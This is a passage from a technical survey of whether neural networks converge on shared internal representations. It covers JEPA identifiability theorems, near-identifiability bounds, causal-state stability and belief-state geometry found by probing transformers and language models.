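Suppose captions in the dog-and-bus world use "dog" for both breeds. The text learner now distinguishes only two events, "dog" and "bus", and places them 1.48 apart. The image learner still places the breeds 1.18 apart and each of them 1.58 from the bus, so no rotation can turn one representation into the other. Huh and colleagues propose that agreement would then rise only to a limit set by the information the senses share, and they found that longer captions align better with images. This weaker claim is plausible, but they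 do not prove it.

They also tested the argument on colours by computing the PMI of colours in nearby pixels and converting it into distances. After a rotation, the layout roughly resembled both human colour perception and the layout of colour words in language models. Colour is a favourable case because everyday words distinguish colours fairly well.

### A theorem for joint-embedding networks

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a convergence theorem for another family of learners in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give the two members of a positive pair similar vectors, while a second requirement stops it from giving every input the same vector. In the version with the clearest proof, the network minimizes the average squared distance within positive pairs, and the second requirement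 is whitening, which means that the network's k output coordinates must have mean zero and variance one and be uncorrelated.

In the dog-and-bus world, a network with one coordinate could store 1 for both dogs and −1 for the bus, which gives an average squared distance of 1 between successive scenes. It could instead separate the breeds by storing √2 for a spaniel, −√2 for a poodle and 0 for a bus, but this raises the average to 1.5. Mixtures of these two codes give averages in between, so the first code is best, and only its sign is arbitrary. In general, a network with k coordinates stores the k uncorrelated functions of the scene that correlate most strongly across positive pairs. The solution is unique up to rotation if the k-th correlation is strictly larger than the next, a condition called a spectral gap.

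The convergence theorem assumes that each kind of data, or modality, gives every state of the world its own observation, and that the positive pairs in every modality join the same states with the same probabilities. Each network then solves the same problem with the states labeled differently. If the solution is unique up to rotation, any two networks' representations differ only by a single rotation, even though neither was trained on the other's data.

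This common geometry depends on the training objective as well as on the world. A whitened network with two coordinates gives dog-against-bus and spaniel-against-poodle equal variance. It therefore puts the two breeds 2.83 apart and a spaniel only 2.45 from a bus, whereas the contrastive learner put the spaniel closer to the poodle than to the bus. The same positive pairs determine a single geometry for each learner, but the two geometries differ in which scenes are neighbours.

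Balestriero and LeCun also bound the disagreement when the modalities have different positive pairs. For each modality, let K be the table of pair probabilities P(a,b)/√(P(a)P(b)). After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two representations is at most

(2√2/δ) ‖K₁ − K₂‖,

where ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the tables, and δ is the size of the spectral gap in one of them. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of a slightly sharper form of this bound. A small gap makes the bound useless, so the directions that correlate most strongly across pairs, if large gaps set them apart, have the best protection. The captions that say only "dog" illustrate this, since a one-coordinate text network would still store dog against bus and agree perfectly with the image network.

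### Good and bad views

Real observations also contain details that vary within a scene, such as the lighting in a photograph or the wording of a caption. Balestriero and LeCun call these details nuisance because no rotation can match a photograph's lighting to its caption's wording. A network has good views if each positive pair consists of separate observations of related scenes, such as two captions of one photograph, and bad views if each pair consists of two altered copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or the same sentence with different words masked.

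Two crops of a photograph share its lighting. If lighting correlates more strongly between crops than the k-th most stable feature of the scene does, the network devotes at least one coordinate to nuisance. With good views the nuisance varies independently within each pair, so, given a suitable spectral gap, the best solution ignores it. For two whitened networks, the average squared error after the best rotation is at least

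2k(1 − ρ),

where ρ measures how much of a network's representation the scene explains, and the formula uses the lower of the two networks' values. It equals 1 for a network that stores only facts about the scene. Unrelated representations have an error of 2k.

Bad views can still connect different observations of a scene. Masking most of the words in two captions of the scene may leave the same text, which links them. With weak masking, it takes a great deal of data for such matches to link all the descriptions of one scene. Strong masking also produces matches between different scenes, and more data doesn't remove those.

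### Two objections to uniqueness

Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, pointed out a problem with the simplest kind of good view. If both members of every positive pair show exactly the same state, every function of the state has a correlation of 1 across pairs, and the spectral gap disappears. In the dog-and-bus world, one network could store the distinction between dogs and buses, and another the distinction between spaniels and poodles. Both would have zero loss, but their representations would be uncorrelated. With 60 states and eight coordinates, the equally good solutions form a 436-dimensional set, and rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of those dimensions. The problem does not arise when a network has enough coordinates to store every function of the state.

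The theorem allows positive pairs that join different states, as successive scenes do, and Li's objection doesn't apply to that case. Captions also join different states in practice, because the same caption can fit several photographs. But this violates the theorem's assumption that observations determine the state. Li shows that a solution unique up to rotation can still exist for such incomplete observations if they have a spectral gap of their own. That solution depends on what the observations leave out, so captions and photographs may have different solutions.

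The other objection concerns the objective in Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, which pushes the distribution of vectors towards a Gaussian bell curve. They assume uniqueness for this objective and prove it only for whitening. *Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) gives a counterexample with two scenes and two observations of each. A network that ignores nuisance gives both observations of a scene the same value, so it can output only two values. These fit a bell curve poorly, and the loss is at least 0.418. Spreading the four observations over 1.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −1.3 reduces the loss to less than 0.369. Every best solution therefore distinguishes the two observations of at least one scene, and swapping those two gives another best solution that is not a mirror image of the first.

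Xu proves that nuisance can also survive when the network must both satisfy whitening and match a Gaussian. In Xu's 512-dimensional example, the guaranteed share of nuisance is only 0.015%, and two of the 513 scenes make up half the data. The example refutes the general claim of uniqueness but doesn't show that the effect is large in trained networks.

### Next-token prediction as a bad view

For a text x followed by the token y, a language model's loss is

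−f(x)·g(y) + log Σ exp( f(x)·g(y′) ), summed over the possible tokens y′.

Balestriero and LeCun observe that this has the form of a JEPA. The first term pulls the text's vector towards the vector for its next token, and the second keeps all the vectors from becoming alike. Each positive pair is a text and its continuation, which share an author, style and choice of words. By analogy with bad views, they expect language models to use coordinates for these features and to agree less with image networks. They call this "a prediction to test rather than a corollary" because their proof covers only a single whitened network. The softmax model, by contrast, has separate functions for texts and tokens and is unique at best up to an invertible linear map.

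They also suggest why language models come to resemble image networks mainly as the models grow. Texts with the same likely next token get similar vectors, which only weakly links descriptions of the same scene. Connecting all the descriptions of a scene this way would take a great deal of text.

An optimal next-token predictor has to keep style and wording because they affect which word comes next; they are a nuisance only for agreement with images. Xu tested this with an artificial token whose probability depended on both the scene and the wording. A whitened JEPA with good views matched the scene more closely than a next-token network did. But when Xu added a little noise to the stored values and fitted a simple output layer, the JEPA's log loss was 0.97 bits per token, against 0.56 for the next-token network. The JEPA did slightly better when the token didn't depend on wording, though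 that check used only one trained network of each kind. So predicting text optimally conflicts with matching an image network exactly wherever text contains predictive detail that images lack.

### What the experiments found

To isolate the effect of views, Balestriero and LeCun trained three text networks of the same size on captions of 29,000 photographs, five per photograph, without the images. The good-view network paired different captions of a photograph, the bad-view network paired fragments of one caption, and the third predicted the next token. They then fitted a linear map to about 1,000 image–caption pairs to align each text network with DINOv2, an image network trained without text. For 1,000 new photographs, the correct caption ranked first 24.6% of the time with the good-view network, 13.3% with the bad-view network and 11.8% with the next-token network. Training the next-token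 network on two captions of the same photograph at a time raised its score only to 13.7%, so information about which captions belong together doesn't by itself explain the difference.

They also estimated how much of each text representation the scene explained, using its 32 leading directions, and compared the theoretical minimum error with the measured error. Unrelated representations would have an error of 64.

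| Text network | Share explained by scene (ρ) | Minimum error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.804 | 12.6 | 33.5 |
| Bad views | 0.655 | 22.1 | 39.4 |
| Next token | 0.608 | 25.1 | 40.3 |

The order is as predicted, but even the good-view network's error is more than half that of unrelated representations, which is far from agreement up to a rotation. The theorem doesn't guarantee such agreement here, because DINOv2 learns from crops of single photographs and is itself a bad-view network.

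Balestriero and LeCun used videos to vary the views of both images and text, because each clip supplies many frames and many captions. They measured nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of each item's ten closest neighbours that two representations have in common, which is 0.01 by chance. The overlap was 0.067 with good views of both images and text, 0.059 with good views of text only, 0.043 for images only and 0.039 for neither.

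In the largest experiment, they trained text networks with 109 million parameters on texts about 940 million web images. They then measured nearest-neighbour overlap with DINOv2 on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia.

| Text network | Overlap with DINOv2 |
|---|---|
| Good views | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text network, trained on image–text pairs | 0.124 |
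| Next token, same texts as good views | 0.111 |
| Bad views, same texts as good views | 0.088 |

A good-view network reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the level the next-token network reached after 900 million. The claim that good views need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. The average of 0.184 leaves out one run, trained with a different setting, that reached 0.121. Including it lowers the average to 0.168.

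The result of the comparison with large language models depends heavily on the training texts. Each web image came with its original description and two captions written by an AI system that could see the image. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with a paraphrase by a text-only model, and the overlap for good views fell from 0.107 to 0.060. Bad views of the original descriptions alone scored 0.055. When they used only the two AI-written captions for 50 million images, good views scored 0.096 and bad views 0.092, although good views were more clearly ahead at finding the right caption (38.6% against 32.5%). Good views consistently helped, but literal descriptions of the images sometimes raised the overlap more than good views did. The researchers also tuned their training settings only for the good-view network.

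A fitted formula predicts caption retrieval from the number of training samples, the number of images and the share of good views. Its typical error on 85 further runs was 0.9 percentage points, about the difference between two runs with different random starts. It overestimated retrieval by about four points for much longer training with good views.

Another experiment tested whether a rotation is the right relation between image and text representations. Balestriero and LeCun trained a decoder to turn text vectors back into captions, then gave it image vectors after a map fitted to 30,000 image–caption pairs. They scored the results by their similarity to human captions. On new photographs from the same collection, an unrestricted linear map scored 0.531 and a rotation 0.504. On a different collection, the rotation scored 0.802 and the unrestricted map 0.635. This favours a shared geometry,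 though a rotation also has fewer adjustable numbers and so is less likely to overfit. (The two representations had different numbers of coordinates, so the "rotation" was a linear map with perpendicular rows of equal length, which the theorem doesn't cover.)

Matching the overall shapes of the two sets of vectors can produce a map even without any image–caption pairs. Balestriero and LeCun did this with an existing method and used the map to classify pictures from the names of their classes. On a set of ten classes, accuracy was 86.0% for the good-view network and 25.5% for the next-token network trained on the same texts. But Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model, reached 83.4%, so next-token prediction doesn't prevent a network from acquiring a geometry that fits images.

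## Do nearly optimal predictors have nearly the same representation?

The theorems on linear identifiability and causal states assume that forecasts are exactly right, or at least exactly equal. No trained network meets that condition, so the theorems matter in practice only if nearly equal forecasts lead to nearly equal representations. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* calls this property near-identifiability.

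The coin predictor from the earlier sections has this property. Suppose small errors in its stored log-odds of heads raise its average log loss to 0.001 bits above the minimum. Each count of heads occurs a quarter of the time, so the extra loss after any one count is at most 0.004 bits. This keeps every stored value within 0.2 of the correct log-odds. The correct log-odds for neighbouring counts differ by at least 0.8, so the stored values keep the same order and roughly the same spacing.

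The coin is a favourable case because both outcomes are always fairly likely. Suppose it can also land on its edge, with a probability of one in a million regardless of earlier tosses. One softmax predictor correctly stores two coordinates, the log-ratios of heads to tails and of edge to tails. Another has the correct ratio of heads to tails but gives the edge a probability of one in a million if the first toss was heads and one in a billion if it was tails. The second predictor's average log loss is only about 0.000004 bits above the minimum.

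But the second predictor puts HTT and THT 6.9 apart on the edge coordinate, more than twice the distance between no heads and three heads on the other coordinate. The optimal predictor gives HTT and THT the same vector, so no linear map can turn its representation into the second predictor's. The diversity condition holds with three outcomes and two coordinates, so the two representations would have to be linearly related if the forecasts were exactly equal.

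### Permuting the outcome vectors

Nielsen and colleagues prove a general result of this kind in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* Two softmax models with at least two coordinates and enough outcomes for the diversity condition can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence between them while their input vectors stay far from any linear relation.

To illustrate the construction, suppose a network uses two coordinates to sort pictures into cats, dogs, ships and trucks. Its outcome vectors all have length L and point east for cats, north for dogs, west for ships and south for trucks. Each picture has a vector of length 1 that points closest to the outcome vector of its own class. To build the second network, we swap the outcome vectors for ships and trucks, so that the one for ships now points south and the one for trucks points west. We also rotate the vector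 of every ship and truck picture by 90 degrees, so that it keeps its angle to its class's outcome vector. The vectors for cats and dogs stay the same.

No linear map relates the two sets of picture vectors. The cat and dog vectors are the same in both sets and span the plane, so a linear map would have to leave every vector in place, but the ship and truck vectors have moved. Nielsen and colleagues show that there may not even be a continuous map between the sets. If there are pictures arbitrarily close to the border between ships and dogs on both sides, two vectors that were almost touching across it end up far apart.

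One ship's vector lies 20 degrees from west, on the side of the dogs. With L = 3, both networks give "ship" a probability of 0.84, but the first gives "dog" 0.14 and the second gives "truck" 0.14. The KL divergence between the two forecasts is 0.71 bits. With L = 18, both networks give "ship" a probability of 0.99998, and the divergence is 0.0007 bits, although no picture's vector has changed.

The divergence falls because it multiplies each outcome's log-ratio by the first network's probability for that outcome. As L grows from 3 to 18, the difference between the networks' natural log-probabilities for "dog" grows in proportion to L, from 3.8 to 23, but the first network's probability for "dog" shrinks exponentially, from 0.14 to 0.00002.

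Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect on their own permuted pair. They compared the representations by mean canonical correlation, which matches the directions in which two representations correlate most strongly and averages those correlations. It is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the representations and 0 if they have no linear relation.

| Length of outcome vectors | KL divergence (natural logarithms) | Mean canonical correlation |
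|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The proof of linear identifiability recovers an input's vector from the ratios between outcome probabilities, and it relies on the ratio between two one-in-a-billion outcomes as much as on any other. But errors in the ratios between such rare outcomes have almost no effect on KL divergence.

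Both networks in a permuted pair can also be nearly optimal. If every picture has only one correct label, the log loss of both goes to zero as L grows. Text is different because the next word is usually uncertain. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so two language models could disagree about the tens of thousands of others with almost no increase in loss.

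### Ten classes in two dimensions

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained ten networks from different random starts, each with a two-dimensional final representation in which the pictures of each class formed a cluster. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one network, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55.

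Automobiles and trucks were neighbours in all ten networks, as were cats and dogs. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five, and frogs came between them in four of the others. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that a network would make more mistakes if it placed very similar classes far apart, but that the remaining classes can go in several equally good places.

This is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The two networks were about equally good and had different representations, but neither was nearly optimal. Their test loss was 1.2, far from zero, and always giving each class a probability of one tenth would give a loss of 2.3. Their forecasts were not close either, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Two coordinates also leave little room for ten classes, so I would expect chance differences in how the classes are arranged to matter more here than in an ordinary network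 with hundreds of coordinates.

### Counting unlikely outcomes

Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between forecasts that does control the representation. They choose a reference outcome y₀ and, for each other outcome y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation over inputs of log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)]. For two models with forecasts p and p′, they compute

standard deviation over x of [ log p(y|x) / ψ(y) − log p′(y|x) / ψ′(y) ].

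They do the same with y₀ in place of y inside the logarithms, then swap the roles of inputs and outcomes, repeat the calculation, and take the largest result. Two further terms, with a tiny weight, compare the values of ψ directly. They call the result the log-likelihood variance distance.

The formula doesn't weight outcomes by probability, so an outcome that almost never happens counts as much as a common one. With tails as the reference, the edge alone gives a value of about 0.90 for the two predictors of the coin with an edge, even though their forecasts differ by only millionths of a bit. For the permuted pair in the table, the distance stays at about 1.32 for every length.

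If this distance is at most ε and the models have M coordinates, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε. Dissimilarity ranges from 0, which requires an invertible linear relation, to 1, so the bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, far outside that range. The bound is also loose. When Nielsen and colleagues added noise to a model's vectors until the distance reached 0.25, where the bound allows any dissimilarity, the measured dissimilarity was no more than 0.1. Like the exact theorem, the bound requires the diversity condition and applies only to the final layer.

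In another experiment, they trained small networks to sort points in a plane into between 4 and 18 classes, using 20 random starts for each network width and keeping the networks with over 90% accuracy. As the hidden layers widened from 16 to 256 neurons, the networks' forecasts became closer, as measured by the new distance, and their representations became more alike. A low log loss doesn't by itself guarantee this similarity, so something else about wide networks or their training must favour similar solutions. The networks were tiny, with two-dimensional representations, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

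*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) compares models by the differences between their logits, the inner products that the softmax turns into probabilities. A small logit distance guarantees that two models' representations are nearly linearly related. A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only under strong assumptions, and even then the resulting guarantee is usually too weak to be useful. The paper also tests distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Students that matched the teacher's logits preserved its representation better than students that minimized KL divergence.

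### When the loss measures the vectors

Joint-embedding networks are less exposed to this problem because their loss measures distances between the vectors themselves. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) considers a world with a Gaussian hidden state whose correlation across a positive pair is c. Suppose a network satisfies the whitening condition exactly and its loss is δ above the minimum. Then some rotation of the true state matches the network's representation with an average squared error of at most

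D + D², where D = δ / (2c(1−c)).

With c = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and each coordinate scaled to have variance 1, the limit is 0.059. The factor c(1−c) = c − c² is a spectral gap, the difference between the correlation of the state and that of its most stable nonlinear function. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the result to certain other distributions, where the squared error is again proportional to the excess loss divided by a gap.

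These theorems control the average error over inputs, so the vector for a rare input can still be far from where it should be.

### Machines with almost the same output

In sequence prediction, histories can be rare as well as outcomes. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies whether machines that produce nearly the same sequences must have nearly the same states. When the output is exactly the same, the smallest linear models are unique up to an invertible linear map, and predictive models all reduce to the same causal states.

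Cifuentes compares two machines using an approximate reduction, which assigns each state of one machine to a state of the other so that every state of the other is used. The reduction has error δ if, for every state and action, the two machines' joint distributions over the next outcome and the next assigned state differ by at most δ in total variation distance, and their starting distributions do too. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It is never more than 1, so an error of 1 permits any assignment.

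For unrestricted machines, there may be no common form even approximately. Consider a machine with two buttons. At the first press it prints a dollar sign, and at every later press it prints the same digit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever buttons the user chooses. We can build it in two ways:

- The first design flips one coin at the first press and then prints the result forever.
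- The second design flips two coins at the first press. The second press selects one of them, the left button for the first coin and the right button for the second, and the machine prints that coin's result forever.

Nobody can tell the designs apart from their output. But the second, two-coin design may be in a state where the left button would certainly give 0 and the right button would certainly give 1. Suppose both designs reduce to some third machine with error δ. Each state of the third machine stands for a state of the first design, so it prints the same symbol with probability at least 1−δ whichever button the user presses. For at least one button, that symbol is wrong for the two-coin state that the third machine's state also stands for. The third machine would then have to print both the wrong symbol and the right one with probability at least 1−δ each when that button is pressed,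 which is possible only if δ is at least 1/2.

The two designs produce exactly the same output, so imperfect prediction is not the obstacle here. The second design's state specifies what the other button would have produced, which no history could reveal. Predictive models exclude this kind of information by definition.

### Linear models are stable

For the smallest linear models, Cifuentes finds that a small disturbance to the process causes a proportionally small error in matching the disturbed model to the original. The proof uses a table with a row for every history and a column for every future, where each entry is the probability of that history followed by that future. The rows serve as the states of a smallest linear model. If two processes give nearly the same probability to every sequence, the corresponding rows of their tables are close. A linear map then takes the disturbed model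 to the original with an error of at most 2Γε, where ε is the size of the disturbance and Γ depends only on the original process and the histories and futures used to build the map.

In the alarm example from the section on memory, the hidden regime is quiet or busy. We can build the map from just the chance of an alarm at any step, 0.5, and the chance of two in a row, 0.346, which gives a Γ of about 24. If the regime persisted with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, past alarms would carry almost no information about future ones, and Γ would be about 700. So a representation is less stable when the memory it describes barely affects the forecasts.

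Cifuentes measures the disturbance by the largest total variation distance over output sequences of any length. This measure is so strict that if the alarm in the busy regime sounds with probability 0.89 instead of 0.9, the distance is 1, because one can almost certainly tell from a long enough record which process produced it. But the proof requires only the weaker condition that no single sequence's probability changes by more than ε. The change from 0.9 to 0.89 alters no sequence's probability by more than about 0.008, so the map still exists, with an error of at most 0.39 on a scale where the starting vector has length 1.

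The result holds only for small disturbances, up to about 0.04 for the alarm. The disturbed process may need a larger model than the original, in which case the map discards the extra dimensions. The result also covers only the smallest models. A linear model with unnecessary dimensions also maps to the original, but Cifuentes gives no general limit on the error.

### Rare histories

Causal states are much more fragile. A process that produces independent fair bits has one causal state, because every history implies the same future. We can change the process so that if the first 20 bits are all zeros, every later bit is zero too. This happens in about one in a million runs, and the total variation distance between the two processes is 2⁻²⁰.

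An exactly optimal predictor of the disturbed process needs 22 causal states: 20 to count the opening zeros, from 0 to 19, one for the endless zeros and one for ordinary fair bits. A predictor with a single state, which gives each bit a probability of one half, loses less than a millionth of a bit per digit on average. But the state of endless zeros produces a zero with certainty, so any reduction to the one-state machine has an error of at least 1/2. With any other common machine, the error is still at least 1/4. Replacing 20 with a larger number makes the processes as close as we like but doesn't reduce either limit, and neither does discounting the distant future.

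Cifuentes restores stability with a distance that compares the two processes' futures after every possible history and takes the largest difference, however improbable the history. In the example, this distance is 1, because after 20 zeros one process continues with fair bits and the other with zeros forever. (It is also 1 whenever some history is possible in only one of the processes.)

Let Δ be the smallest difference between the futures of any two causal states of the original process. If the new distance is at most ε, where ε is less than both 1 and Δ/2, the disturbed causal states reduce to the original ones with an error of at most ε. This is because two histories that share a causal state in the disturbed process have futures in the original process that differ by at most 2ε. That is less than Δ, so the two histories must also share a causal state in the original process.

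One of Cifuentes's examples is a process with three symbols that repeats its last symbol with probability 1/2 and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Making the first symbol slightly more likely to be a 0 than a 1 changes the forecast made before any symbol is seen, but none of the later forecasts. Δ is 1/6 for this process, so the theorem applies to changes smaller than 1/12.

The theorem covers few changes beyond this kind. If the probability of a repeat rises from 0.5 to 0.51, the distance jumps to 1, because the futures are still infinitely long and a long enough record is sufficient to distinguish the two processes. Yet their causal states match one for one, with an error of only 0.01, so the condition is sufficient for stability but far from necessary.

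The permuted networks and the 20 zeros exploit the same property of average log loss. Suppose a predictor's natural log-probability for an outcome y after a history h is wrong by a small amount d. The average cost is about

P(h) · P(y|h) · d² / 2.

Nielsen and colleagues make P(y|h) small, and Cifuentes makes P(h) small. In both cases the representations still differ, but the difference adds almost nothing to the loss. Each of the stricter distances removes one of these two weights. Training on log loss keeps both, and a predictor trained on a few thousand sequences from the disturbed process will probably never encounter the 20 zeros. What it stores for such a history then depends on its architecture and on how it learns from the other sequences.

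## Do trained networks find the minimal representation?

In theory, a trained network can predict well with many different internal representations. Log loss doesn't penalize it for keeping detail that doesn't affect its predictions or for most relabellings of its internal states, and it barely penalizes errors in rare cases. To find out which representations networks learn, researchers train small ones on artificial data for which they can calculate the optimal representation.

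### Belief states in a small transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer to predict the output of Mess3, a source with three hidden states, A, B and C, each of which tends to emit its own letter. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later used a version in which the source stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.6 and each other letter with probability 0.2.

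An optimal predictor can work from its belief state, the probabilities of the three hidden states given the letters so far.

| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| B, A | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about A, B or C. A new letter moves every point towards one corner, so the set of all reachable beliefs is a fractal made up of three shrunken, bent copies of itself.

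Shai and colleagues recorded the 64 activations of the network's last layer for every possible input and fitted a linear regression, called a linear probe, to predict the three probabilities from the activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the rest. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fit improved gradually during training, as the log loss fell.

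The probe shows that the beliefs are a linear function of the activations, but not that the activations contain nothing else. It therefore tests whether the representation is sufficient, not whether it is minimal. In Mess3 the beliefs are also hard to distinguish from the next-letter forecast. With the numbers above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.26 plus 0.22 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for B and C. A network that stored only the next-letter probabilities would therefore pass the test.

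Piotrowski and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer and found a different fractal between its two stages, attention and the feed-forward network. Attention adds up contributions from earlier letters. In their account, each letter contributes the change it would make to the belief on its own, multiplied by 0.55 for every step since it appeared. After a long run of As, this sum gives A a probability of 0.93, but the correct probability is 0.82. The feed-forward network then corrects the fractal's shape. The intermediate representation reflects how attention works, so a network that updates its belief one letter at a time would not need it.

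### Histories with the same next-token forecast

Shai and colleagues used a second source to separate beliefs from next-token forecasts. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Suppose one observer knows that a new triple is about to start, and another knows that a triple has just started with 0. For both, the next bit is a fair coin flip, but the second observer also knows that the bit after it will match it.

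This source has 36 belief states, many of which share a next-token forecast. The network still represented them separately, but a linear probe could recover them only from the activations of all the layers together, not from any single layer. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the recovered ones, compared with 31% for distances between next-token forecasts. The last layer had lost some of the distinctions, which does not harm prediction because only the next forecast depends on that layer.

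Optimal prediction doesn't require all of this. A network that carries its memory forward must keep histories with different futures in separate states (the causal states), but a transformer can use the whole text at every step. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implication for transformers is "much less obvious". They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore produced a more orderly solution than minimizing the loss requires.

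*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) encourages a minimal representation by adding a training objective that makes a transformer predict its own next hidden state. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi's theorem on updatable memories explains why this objective pushes the network towards a belief state.

### Quantum and post-quantum models

The smallest linear models of a process can have negative weights, unlike ordinary machines with hidden states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, reported finding linear models in networks for sequences without actions. Cifuentes wrote in August 2026 that no experiment had yet found networks containing linear transducers, which model systems that respond to actions.

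They used two sources that no machine with finitely many ordinary hidden states can generate. One, the Bloch Walk, emits four symbols, and a single quantum bit is enough to generate it. Its belief states lie in a disc. The other, the Moon process, has a three-dimensional linear model but no finite quantum model. (According to *Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (2025), ordinary, quantum and more general models can all be rewritten in one linear form, which makes it possible to check whether two of them generate the same process.)

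A linear probe recovered the predicted shapes from the activations of all the trained networks, which included transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. The networks ran on ordinary computers. "Quantum" here describes the shape of the set of beliefs, and a list of real numbers can represent a point in either a disc or a triangle.

Riechers and colleagues compared the angles between recovered beliefs with the angles between the true ones and found almost perfect agreement, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.99 and 1. For ordinary models that use only the last three symbols, R² was between 0.36 and 0.56 on these two sources. They measured the angles after the linear fit, so the result supports sameness up to a linear map but is weak evidence about the angles in the networks themselves. The experiment shows that these networks did not learn just a short-memory approximation.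 On the Bloch Walk, however, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, as they do for Mess3, so the experiment can't distinguish a belief about the whole future from a good forecast of the next symbol.

### Several processes at once

When a source consists of independent parts, a predictor can store its beliefs in two ways. For two hidden coins that show heads with probabilities p and q, it can store the joint probabilities pq, p(1−q) and (1−p)q, or just p and q. Each version can be computed from the other, but pq is not a linear function of p and q, so the two versions fail the linear test.

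In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks into one stream with 432 different tokens. Nothing in the tokens revealed the five parts. Joint beliefs about all five parts vary in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part vary in only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. Each part had its own two-dimensional subspace, and these subspaces were nearly perpendicular.

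The network's representation is therefore much smaller than the smallest linear model of its data, which has 243 dimensions counting the fixed total. This is possible because the network's updates aren't linear. Part of the reduction comes from the softmax layer. A token's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its five parts, so an optimal last layer needs at most 12 dimensions to produce the forecasts.

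A variant with noise is better evidence that the networks are biased toward storing the parts separately. The researchers replaced some tokens with random ones, which made beliefs about the parts correlated, so storing them separately lost predictive information. The networks still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later used more dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy, while with little noise they kept the separate code. Narrow simple recurrent networks behaved similarly, but the pattern was less clear in wider ones.

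In November 2026, *Beliefs in feedback* extended this to two agents that respond to each other. If the observer's beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent as it watches, so a predictor can store them separately. Transformers trained on such interactions contained a separate linear representation of each agent's belief state. This brings the experiments closer to the transducers that Cifuentes had in mind.

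### Belief states in large language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six publicly available language models, the largest with 9 billion parameters. They gave each model a sequence of 20,000 letters from one of 40 artificial sources. The models had no training on these sources, so they had to infer the pattern from the sequence itself. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

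A probe can find structure that a network doesn't use, and that was a particular risk here because the main model had 4,096 activations per layer and the researchers fitted each probe to only 1,000 positions. Scoring the probes on other positions rules out simple memorization. But the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences with no long-range pattern, so part of the high score comes from general information about recent letters. For most sources, the score was higher when the full pattern was present, and the size of the gap followed the theory's predictions.

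The choice of sources also matters. Thirty of the 40 sources were new designs, and in most of those the next-letter probabilities don't determine the beliefs. In two of the three new families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than either the probabilities or their logarithms. The third family gave mixed results.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations to encode a different belief. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the model's forecast moved to the one implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. Since a belief includes the next-token forecast, it remains unclear whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions. They had also chosen sources that the models predicted well, so we can't infer from the results how common such representations are.

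### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks that perform modular addition with perfect accuracy seem to use different methods. Each network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that many networks place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, and then use one of two methods.

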